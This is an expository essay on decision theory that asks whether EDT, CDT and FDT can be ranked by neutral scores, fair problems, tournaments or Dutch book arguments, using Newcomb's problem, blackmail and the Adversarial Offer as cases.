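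Comparing people by the theory they follow can give a different result from comparing them by the act they perform, even if both comparisons use only actual records. In the smoking lesion case, people who refrain get less cancer than people who smoke, so the comparison by act favours EDT. But suppose that the lesion has no influence on which theory people adopt, and that the correlation between smoking and cancer comes from people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. Followers of EDT and CDT then get cancer equally often, but followers of CDT also get the pleasure of smoking, so the comparison by theory favours CDT.

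A miracle when the agent's makeup took shape favours taking one box, provided the predictor examines the agent afterwards. It also favours paying in counterfactual mugging if it happens before the toss, so an updateless theory does best in both problems. It matters whether the miracle changes the agent's behaviour or the theory the agent applies. The post describes demons who punish agents for applying a certain theory, or for having programmers who accept it. Such a demon could ruin a follower of CDT and spare someone who made the same choices for other reasons. The last six readings therefore favour no theory in general, and the result depends on which situations agents will face. The two readings about programmers matter mainly to people who build agents.

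The post also compares Newcomb's problem to a decision that nobody can really make. Someone who has fallen from the Empire State Building is passing the fifth floor, and "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending something he can't do. According to the post, a predictable agent likewise can't choose anything except what it does choose. That comparison is strained. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that participants are free in the ordinary sense to think again and change their minds, which doesn't require indeterminism. He also points out that EDT and CDT already conflict when predictions are only fairly good. The eight readings don't depend on the comparison, though. They differ because they change different things about the agent, and they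 would still differ if the predictor were often wrong.

### A score for imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to supply the missing score. He rejects the conditional score and the intervention score because they compare acts rather than the theories that lead to them, and because theories need a common measure. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and scores theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone followed d.

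He proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT on two assumptions. The first is that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to maximise. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because a predictor may respond to someone's theory as well as to her age or education. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Then CDT beats EDT if

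Δ < small prize / large prize

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor remains 99% accurate whichever theory the policy-maker imposes, Δ is 0.98 and EDT yields $979,000 more per person than CDT. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, which the policy-maker's intervention doesn't change, Δ is 0 and CDT yields $1,000 more per person.

Sjölander's measure applies the same test to every theory, but a follower of EDT still has reason to object to it. Suppose education influences both which theory people adopt and what the predictor forecasts. Followers of EDT may then find a million dollars far more often than followers of CDT, even though imposing EDT on everyone would put no extra money in any box. Sjölander counts only the effect of imposing a theory, but someone with evidential views could instead count the average winnings of people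 who follow it, E(U | D = d), where D is a person's theory. These two scores for theories differ in the same way as the intervention and conditional scores for acts.

The same measure ranks a third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, above CDT whenever both assumptions hold. It tells each agent to choose the act with the highest utility for her, whereas CDT, as he defines it, uses the average utility for the population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. Followers of CDT who know the averages all smoke, so 60% of them do well. Followers of personal decision theory all do well, because his first assumption gives each of them correct beliefs about what smoking would do to her. But many causalists would say that someone who knew this about herself should use it, so personal decision theory ranks higher largely because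 its followers are given better information.

Sjölander says that the right measure depends on one's perspective, and he doesn't expect everyone to accept his framework. A policy-maker who wants to know the effects of an education programme can sensibly estimate E(U(d)). A causalist could agree that E(U(d)) measures those effects and still take both boxes, as Joyce's Rachel does.

### How much the argument proves

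The failure of some scores doesn't show that every score must fail, and Oesterheld himself says only that his claim seems plausible. But the argument can be made stronger for scores that are supposed to measure which choice is better. Suppose two people agree about all the probabilities and both want only money, but one thinks it right to take one box and the other thinks it right to take both. If such a score ranks one option above the other, one of the two can't accept it without giving up her view of this case. If it ranks them equally, it doesn't help settle their disagreement. This also applies to scores that nobody has thought of yet.

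The rival weather forecasters can agree on a score because they predict the weather for the same day, and whether it rains doesn't depend on either forecaster's method. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box or two, and nobody observes what she would have received had she chosen otherwise. We have to suppose that outcome, and decision theories differ on how to do so.

The stronger argument assumes that people treat their decision theory as the final standard for a good choice. Some treat it more as the forecasters treat their methods. A person who follows an updateless policy only because she expects it to make her rich can accept her lifetime earnings as a score, and would switch if another policy earned more. She would still need to decide what "would earn more" means. Yudkowsky's advice to look first at which agents leave with the most money suggests a similar attitude, but most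 causalist philosophers don't share it.

The argument also doesn't rule out comparing theories in other respects. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz counts among EDT's advantages that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence. A causalist can agree and still think that a clear theory may give bad advice. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) draws a parallel with machine learning, where the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that no single property picks out the good learning algorithms. People defend Bayesian learning by pointing to many desirable properties, some of which no other method has. The paper suggests that decision theorists might look for desirable properties that only one family of theories can satisfy. All sides could accept the proofs, but they would also have to agree on which properties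 are desirable.

In everyday decisions the three scores usually agree. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, carrying an umbrella is worth −1, and getting wet is worth −10. Carrying the umbrella scores −1 and leaving it at home scores −3, whether we condition on the act, intervene on it, or choose a policy in advance. The conditional score and the intervention score always agree when an act is no evidence about anything it doesn't cause. The policy score favors the same act as the conditional score when what happens after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. Adherents of all three theories can therefore use any of the scores here, for instance to check someone's arithmetic. But when the scores agree about every option, the theories do too, so the scores can't rank one theory above another.

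The scores sometimes agree even in a case as strange as Newcomb's problem. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is simulated, her choice causes the real box to be full or empty. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does. His conclusion seems to require that the simulated person care about the real person's money. Followers of both theories could accept a score on which one-boxing wins here, but again that score wouldn't favour either theory.

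Whether the remaining disagreement is about values depends on what "values" means. All three formulas use the same value for each outcome, U(o). In Newcomb's problem, the two sides also agree on every number in the first table. A causalist accepts that one-boxing has a conditional score of $990,000, and a follower of EDT accepts that two-boxing has the higher intervention score. They have the same goal and information but disagree about which column should guide the choice. This counts against the narrow claim that every ranking rests on an assumption about goals, and supports the wide claim. *Time's arrow greater than decision theory*, a LessWrong post, describes the disagreement as one about how to model free will, in particular whether to treat a choice as new evidence or as an intervention.

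A follower of EDT might reply that the conditional score does express what the agent wants. Schwarz notes that, on one theory of utility, an act's evidential expected utility equals its utility. On that view, $990,000 measures how much the agent wants it to be true that she takes one box. A causalist can agree that the agent would welcome the news that she takes one box, but deny that this gives her a reason to do so. They would still disagree, though not about the value of money.

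In counterfactual mugging, it is harder to separate the standard from the goal. Suppose a follower of EDT sees that the coin has landed heads, but cares as much about the money she would have received on tails as about the money she actually has. Conditional on her paying, Omega would have given her $10,000 on tails, so she hands over the $100. An updateless agent who cares only about her own actual wealth also pays, so an observer could not tell the two apart by the payment.

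## Would fair test problems or a tournament settle the matter?

To save the comparison by winnings, some defenders of FDT have tried restricting the problems that count. Someone can invent a problem in which the followers of almost any theory, however bad, get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It gives poor advice in most situations, but its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them for following it and punished everyone else. Nobody would count that in the theory's favour. Someone can just as easily invent a problem that makes a theory look bad, such as the one discussed in an exchange in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, where a government tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Since no theory can win everywhere, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT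 appears to match or beat its rivals in *fair* problems.

### Which problems are fair?

Roughly, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in it, not on how she decides. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) gives the example of an offer that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, which is fair. The offer would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet, since two agents who both choose X could then get different amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent's beliefs must be accurate.

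This condition excludes a predictor who scans people's brains and pays anyone who follows CDT. It also excludes a mind reader who pays people in one problem for what they would do in another. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box, not to why.

A causalist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the predictor rewards the agent's disposition by filling a box that her act can't affect. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that followers of EDT would understand "depends on" in terms of evidence, and that EDT will often outperform FDT in problems that are fair in that sense. He sees no independent criterion of fairness by which FDT always does best.

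In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett argues that agents control their dispositions. A policy is a list of problems with an act for each, so anyone who can choose how to act in each problem can choose a policy. On this view, the predictor rewards something that is up to the agent. But Barnett concedes that a causalist could accept this and still deny that a policy's effects bear on which act is rational.

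The condition is also hard to state precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone has a copy of a particular follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Each player's payoff depends only on what she does, yet the follower who was copied can never win, though followers of other theories might. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison is with a causalist who plays against a copy of herself. But they don't know how to construct such parallel games in general and leave a formal definition of fairness as an open problem.

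*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) discusses another hard case, a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human player has heard that his opponent, an updateless agent, is very good at predicting people, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best reply to 9. The payoffs depend only on the two numbers, but the human wrote 9 because of what he had heard about how his opponent makes decisions. If he had known only that it answers 9 with 1, he would have been responding to its policy, and the game would be fair. People often predict what others will do from what they know about how those others think, so it isn't always clear whether someone is responding to a policy or to a way of deciding.

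In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that doing best in fair problems is weak support for FDT, because its defenders can neither define that class of problems nor explain why it is interesting. They might later find a definition, since people often recognise a category before they can define it. But the causalist's objection would remain, because it is about which kind of dependence the definition should mention.

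### What do FDT's higher winnings measure?

The case for FDT rests largely on examples such as the twin prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners follow CDT and want money only for themselves, they defect and get $1,000 each. If both follow FDT, they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. Followers of EDT also cooperate, but in the smoking lesion case they miss out on the pleasure of smoking, which followers of FDT enjoy. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

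Soares and Fallenstein use a version of the dilemma with smaller prizes. Each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. As with the larger prizes, a twin gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. They agree that a programmer who could change the code of one twin, after the copying, should make that twin defect. But a programmer writing the code that both twins will run should make them cooperate, because each will then get 2 instead of 1. Which act earns more therefore depends on whether we imagine changing one twin or both.

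Soares and Fallenstein also argue more generally that an agent that chooses a policy in advance can always choose to respond to each observation as CDT would, whereas an agent that decides only after observing can't always act on the best policy. They conclude that the agent with a policy does better whenever the two methods differ. That is true if we judge the agents before they observe anything, but the ranking can change if we judge them afterwards.

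A blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates this. A blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish damaging information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because once the program is running, paying is much cheaper. Followers of FDT refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Let the blackmailer recognise everyone who would pay, but mistake 0.09% of those who would refuse for payers. Among 10,000 people of each kind, the results are:

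| | Would refuse (FDT) | Would pay (CDT or EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive a threat | 9 | 10,000 |
| Loss per person threatened | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Average loss across all 10,000 | $900 | $1,000 |

FDT does better than CDT if we count everyone, but far worse if we count only people who have received a threat. Schwarz thinks it somewhat more adequate to test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. On that test, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one, and accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should take into account the threats its disposition would prevent.

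MacAskill accepts that it may sometimes be best to be an agent who follows FDT, but denies that this makes FDT the right account of rational choice. Defenders of FDT reply that we shouldn't separate the question of which agent it is best to be from the question of which choices are rational, because the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts. Causalists reject that link, so the results in the table can't settle the disagreement.

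Schwarz doubts that FDT always wins, even over a lifetime. In an example he calls Procreation, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A man in his position who follows CDT has none and is happier.

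Defenders of FDT object that this example singles out their theory, since the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. They would instead compare families in which father and son share a theory. But a father who followed CDT would have had no children, so few followers of CDT would be born to face the choice. We would then have to decide whether never existing counts as a bad result, and for whom.

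The winnings also depend on the agents' goals. Schwarz points out that a proud follower of CDT, who would rather ruin both himself and a blackmailer than submit, also refuses to pay and so attracts few threats. Twins who care about each other can follow CDT and still cooperate. An engineer could therefore get many of FDT's benefits by changing an agent's goals without changing its decision theory.

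### Do followers of different theories face the same problem?

In a LessWrong post, Sylvester Kollin argues that FDT isn't directly comparable to CDT and EDT. He separates the question of what an agent is from two questions about how to decide, namely whether to evaluate acts causally or evidentially, and whether to do so before or after taking one's observations into account. CDT and EDT usually treat an agent as one particular physical thing, while FDT in effect counts every instance of her algorithm as her.

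In the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT and CDT differ only over what an agent is. A causalist who thought of both prisoners as herself would regard both choices as hers and cooperate. Kollin argues that changing what counts as the agent changes the decision problem, because the agent is part of the problem. On the algorithmic view, one agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,000 for each of her instances. On the physical view, two agents each make a choice, and there are four possible combinations. Kollin compares FDT and CDT to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which beings are conscious. The two will often recommend different acts, but that isn't evidence about whether only pleasure matters.

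Kollin supports his argument with a parody called "genetic decision theory", which treats people with the same genes as one agent. When identical twins play the prisoner's dilemma, each should cooperate under this theory because, as one agent, they must act alike. Twins who both follow it end up much richer than twins who follow CDT, but Kollin thinks it would be absurd to conclude from this that people are their genes.

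Readers replied that we can reject the genetic view because it makes false predictions. Identical twins often choose differently. If one follows genetic decision theory and the other follows CDT, the first cooperates and gets nothing, while the second defects and gets $1,001,000. One reader added that we can criticise CDT in the same way, since a causalist in Newcomb's problem wrongly assumes that she has no copy in the predictor's mind. Kollin agrees that the genetic view is bad, but he says we should reject it for its inaccurate predictions. He says we should likewise choose between the physical and algorithmic views based on accuracy rather than winnings.

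Accuracy gives us a reason, independent of anyone's goals, to reject the genetic view, but it doesn't refute CDT. A causalist can know that the predictor has a copy of her, and can correctly predict that her twin will do whatever she does. She denies that this is a reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that followers of CDT can make correct forecasts when they discuss Death in Damascus, where Death perfectly predicts which of two cities a man will be in and kills him there. A follower of CDT knows that Death will find him whichever city he chooses. For $1, he can buy a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escape if he let it decide where to go. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he will turn it down, because he evaluates each city as if Death's location didn't depend on his choice, and so already counts on at least a 50% chance of surviving. They take this mismatch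 between his forecasts and his evaluations as further reason to suspect that CDT is wrong. Schwarz, by contrast, knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict.

Kollin's argument is also compatible with comparing how much money each physical person takes home, since each prisoner leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000 whether we count the pair as one agent or two. He disputes the further claim that the richer pair must have had a better decision rule.

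### Would a tournament help?

If the dispute about single problems can't be settled, a tournament might offer another way to compare the theories, but its winner would depend on how often each kind of problem comes up. Followers of each theory would enter a simulated world where they keep meeting predictors, blackmailers and twins, and whoever ended up with the most would win. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran well-known tournaments of this kind for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

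Consider a tournament that includes only Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion case. The organiser assigns each player a theory, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the lesion is equally common in both groups. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000. Since cancer is equally common too, we can leave it out of the totals:

| | Follower of EDT | Follower of CDT | Difference |
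|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT ahead by $979,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $0 | $1,000 | CDT ahead by $1,000 |

Let q be the share of problems that are Newcomb's problem. EDT's average lead per problem is

q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $980,000 − $1,000

The theories tie when q, the share of problems that are Newcomb's problem, is 1/980, or 10 in every 9,800. If there are only 5 in every 9,800, CDT is ahead by an average of $500 per problem, and if there are 20, EDT is ahead by $1,000. The result also depends on the size of the prizes. If the opaque box held at most $10,000, EDT would lead by only $8,800 in Newcomb's problem, which would have to make up more than about 10% of the tournament for EDT to come out ahead.

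A follower of FDT takes one box and smokes, so she beats the other two in any mixture of these two problems. If the tournament also included a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to followers of CDT and nothing to anyone else, CDT would overtake FDT once such predictors were about 98% as common as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude these predictors as unfair, but someone who wants to know how an agent will do in a particular environment has no reason to leave out any problem the agent will face there.

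The results also depend on who else enters. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Ten followers of FDT who know that they reason alike all vote, and each gains $999,000. Ten followers of CDT don't vote unless they expect the others to. A single follower of FDT among nine followers of CDT who don't vote gains nothing by voting, so she does no better than they do.

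Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person could also outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them, following whichever does better in the problem at hand. In the tournament above, an agent who memorised "take one box, and smoke" would do as well as one who follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT because it gets these results from a single rule, which makes it simpler but doesn't increase its winnings.

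We could base the frequencies on a forecast of real environments if we had particular agents and a particular use in mind. A company that runs negotiating software, for example, could estimate how often the software will deal with copies of itself, how often others will predict its behaviour, and how much will be at stake. If the company had also decided what the software should aim for and how to add up the results, it could work out which design would probably earn the most. Supporters of every theory could accept the answer as a forecast of each design's earnings.

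Some of the disagreement is about such forecasts. Schwarz says Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. If he wanted to build a successful agent, he would give it CDT and make it care about others. Yudkowsky and Soares think problems like Newcomb's are common. They expect AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. Evidence about how often such problems occur could narrow the disagreement about what to build.

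Even if philosophers agreed on how often each problem arises, they would still disagree about rationality. Barnett observes that someone programming an AI can dismiss a problem it would never face in practice, but someone defending a theory of ideal rationality can't. People who agreed on the frequencies could also disagree about whether to count each agent's lifetime or each decision it faces, and that choice reverses the ranking in the blackmail example. A causalist engineer might install FDT because the forecast favours it, and still think the agent makes a mistake whenever it receives a threat and refuses to pay.

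## Do sure losses and long-run results give a neutral test?

The result of a tournament depends on which problems the organiser includes, but an argument from sure loss needs only one problem. A *dominated strategy* is one that is certain to leave the agent worse off than some other strategy open to her. Everyone agrees that such strategies are bad, so a theory that recommends one seems to fail by its own followers' standards.

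### What Dutch books prove

Most arguments of this kind use a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. She will pay $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.02 to get $1.

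Other Dutch books spread the bets over time. Suppose an agent thinks that T has a probability of 0.2, and that S has a probability of 0.5 if T is true. On the standard rule for learning from evidence, called conditionalisation, she should give S a probability of 0.5 if she learns T. But she is disposed to move to 0.6. A bookie who knows this can exploit her with three wagers, at prices that Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses:

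1. He sells her a ticket for $0.02 that pays $0.10 if T is true.
2. He buys a ticket from her for $0.50 that pays $1 if S is true. They cancel this sale if T is false.
3. If T turns out to be true, he sells her a $1 ticket on S for $0.60.

If T is false, she loses the $0.02 she paid for the first ticket. If T is true, she makes $0.08 on the first ticket and $0.50 on the second, and pays $0.60 for the third. The two tickets on S cancel out, so she again loses $0.02.

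According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), each such argument has three premises, only one of which is a mathematical theorem. In the simplest case, the theorem is that an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Defenders of the argument still have to show that degrees of belief commit people to betting prices, and that being open to a sure loss is irrational.

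Even if we grant all that, the result doesn't settle which probabilities an agent should have. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each will pay exactly $1 for the pair of tickets on rain and no rain. No bookie can make either of them lose for certain, although at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. More generally, as Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) point out in *Winning isn't enough*, if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can model her behaviour as maximising expected utility for some prior (a set of starting probabilities) and some utility function. It doesn't follow that she should have any particular prior, or even that she should calculate with one. She could instead work with a range of probabilities, say 20% to 60% for rain, rule out every plan that some other plan beats throughout the range, and pick one of the rest on other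 grounds. She would have to stick to her plan, or keep checking new plans against her original range, because choosing afresh at every step could still lead to an avoidable loss.

The standard theorems also don't distinguish CDT from EDT. They concern bets on events like rain, and the two theories agree about such bets because taking the bet neither influences the event nor gives evidence about it. A Dutch book against only one of the theories needs something like a predictor.

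### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A causalist in Newcomb's problem doesn't volunteer to lose money. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case in which a causalist gives up money that he could simply have kept. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. He has no way of choosing at random. His possible winnings are:

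| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities for the three predictions before he decides. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For a follower of CDT, at least one box therefore has an expected value of $1.50 or more. He buys such a box for $1 and expects to gain at least $0.50.

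An onlooker expects him to lose money, because whichever box he buys will be full only 25% of the time. His average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. A follower of EDT makes the same calculation and buys nothing.

The buyer's figure is an intervention score and the onlooker's is a conditional score. The causalist can therefore reply, as he does in Newcomb's problem, that the onlooker's average is the wrong guide to choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that "the very meaning of ‘expectations’ is the subject of the debate".

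But this reply is less convincing here. After choosing, a two-boxer still thinks she did better than she would have with one box. A buyer who has just paid for box 1, however, thinks it is probably empty. By causal reasoning alone, he now regards his purchase as a mistake, because he thinks he would have been better off buying nothing and better off still buying box 2.

If the seller were never wrong, every buyer would be certain to lose $1, even though no row in the table is worse than another in every column. So whether buying is a dominated strategy depends on what we mean by "certain to be worse". In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worse than two-boxing in every column, yet one-boxers are certain to end up richer than two-boxers.

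Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this ambiguity by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects, as an onlooker would, to lose $0.25 on that purchase. So he pays the $0.20, even though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing, whatever the seller had predicted.

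### How causalists reply

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection some causalists might make that nobody could predict them well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He expects at least one box to be worth $1.05 or more, while she expects to pay out only $0.945 for each dollar she takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and has reportedly won 61% more often than it has lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

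Other causalists add to CDT the condition that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it is still the best option, by causal reasoning, once the agent knows she will do it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but no option is ratifiable in Adversarial Offer. If the buyer knew he would buy box 1, box 2 would look better, and vice versa. If he knew he would buy neither, he would think both boxes were probably full, so buying one would look better.

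Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. On his view, indecision is a state of mind that eventually leads to one act or another, as if by chance. If the seller can foresee the indecision but not its outcome, the buyer gets a full box half the time and makes an average of $0.50. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than a follower of EDT who buys nothing. (If the follower of EDT had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, however, she would also let it choose a box, and would do just as well.)

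The case is harder if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end. Then no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz lists several possible views of such cases: every option is irrational, decision theory gives no answer, it is indeterminate which options are permissible, or we need a backup rule. He isn't sure which is right. In the boxes case, he thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying, and he sees no appeal in the idea that a causalist should buy.

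Schwarz also complains that critics of CDT attack a straw man, an "orthodox" version that evaluates acts by the agent's beliefs before deliberation. Dmitri Gallow replied that he had heard people defend that view in conversation. He also pointed out that Brad Armendt has defended orthodox CDT in print, though Gallow defines it as the view that an act is permissible at a time if and only if it maximises expected utility at that time.

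Which beliefs to use also matters in a case from Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?* An agent can press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and earns her $1 if he didn't. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 either way. Ahmed argues that a causalist should press if she thinks the predictor probably expected her to and knows that she will take the bet. Schwarz answers that her opinion about the prediction should change as she makes up her mind. If she settles on not pressing, she will think that the predictor foresaw this and will expect to make $0.50 on the bet. Pressing and indecision may also be stable, but Schwarz picks the stable state with the best expected payoff. He thus ranks stable states by the payoff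 the agent would expect if she found herself in each, which is close to how EDT ranks acts.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other repairs. A causalist could use a range of probabilities and judge each option by the probability least favourable to it. He would then buy neither box, since either might well be empty, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Or on Tuesday he could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That would save him the $0.20, but wouldn't help if he faced only the Tuesday offer. It would also make his choice in Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. For example, if he had decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined him, he might have to take one box, because at that time he would have wanted to commit to doing so.

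Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The case counts heavily against a causalist who acts on his initial beliefs, since he himself comes to regret the purchase. But it doesn't show that two-boxing is irrational, because a causalist can refuse to buy a box in Adversarial Offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Losses spread over time

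A causalist who would buy a box on Tuesday can also defend what he does on Monday. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, when we judge whether someone is rational, the stages of that person's life are related much as different people are. On his view, what you should believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed earlier, and your beliefs about your own past or future opinions have no special status over your beliefs about other people's opinions.

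Hedden compares Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence, with a room full of physicists who disagree with each other. Only Frank looks irrational, which suggests that people must be consistent with themselves over time but needn't agree with others. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day and so should keep the same view. Hedden also argues from puzzle cases about personal identity, such as a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates. We can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence, without first settling whether either is the original woman.

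DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies this view to choices. A loss spread over time results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom fully controls the other. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the earlier agent wants the later one to leave the $1,000 behind, but the later one gets more by taking both boxes. DiGiovanni rejects the objection that the later agent is choosing a policy and that leaving the $1,000 is the most profitable one. He answers that this policy is most profitable only from the standpoint of someone who hasn't seen the boxes, and that choosing this standpoint assumes what the objector wants to prove. He accepts that the earlier agent should bind the later one if she can, but merely intending to leave the money doesn't bind anyone.

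On this view, the buyer makes no mistake on Monday. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday, and paying $0.20 is the cheapest way to prevent that. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves note that a follower of EDT would also pay on Monday if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday. The only choice left to criticise is the purchase the buyer would have made on Tuesday. To show that it would have been irrational, we have to return to the single offer and ask which expectations should guide him. Someone who thinks rational agents must also act well over time can reject this defence, but the sure loss doesn't establish that further standard.

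Oesterheld and Conitzer don't regard every conflict between earlier and later choices as a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but afterwards she takes both boxes. When the boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would also pay to commit herself, but she takes both boxes once she sees what is in them. In both cases, something happens between the two choices that could justify the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the buyer's inconsistency is worse because nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

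Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes another sequence of choices that costs causalists money, and Schwarz works through it. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box it predicts she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose she takes A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If the predictor expected her to swap, A contains the debt and B is empty. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so a causalist thinks swapping will leave her $40 better off, and she swaps. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with an empty box and has lost $60. A follower of EDT keeps her box and breaks even.

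Gallow compares this loss to people ruining a shared resource by each doing what is best for themselves. Schwarz doesn't think the comparison fits, because the agent wants the same total payoff at both stages, and people who all cared only about the common good wouldn't ruin the resource. He argues instead that the game disfavours causalists, because the predictor puts a debt in the box that a causalist will take first but nothing in the box that a follower of EDT will take first. So even a certain loss brings back the old argument about whether causalists and followers of EDT had equal opportunities.

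Other philosophers think that a sequence can be irrational even if each step is acceptable. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* opens with someone who trades a banana for an apple, then trades back, and ends up worse off. Her behaviour seems irrational, though it is hard to say what she did wrong at either moment. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose work Andreou discusses, likewise holds that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Ahmed makes a similar argument against causalists. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* explains that the simplest case for two-boxing is that you shouldn't choose an act that you know will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences, so a causalist who accepts the time-slice view has to explain why it doesn't.

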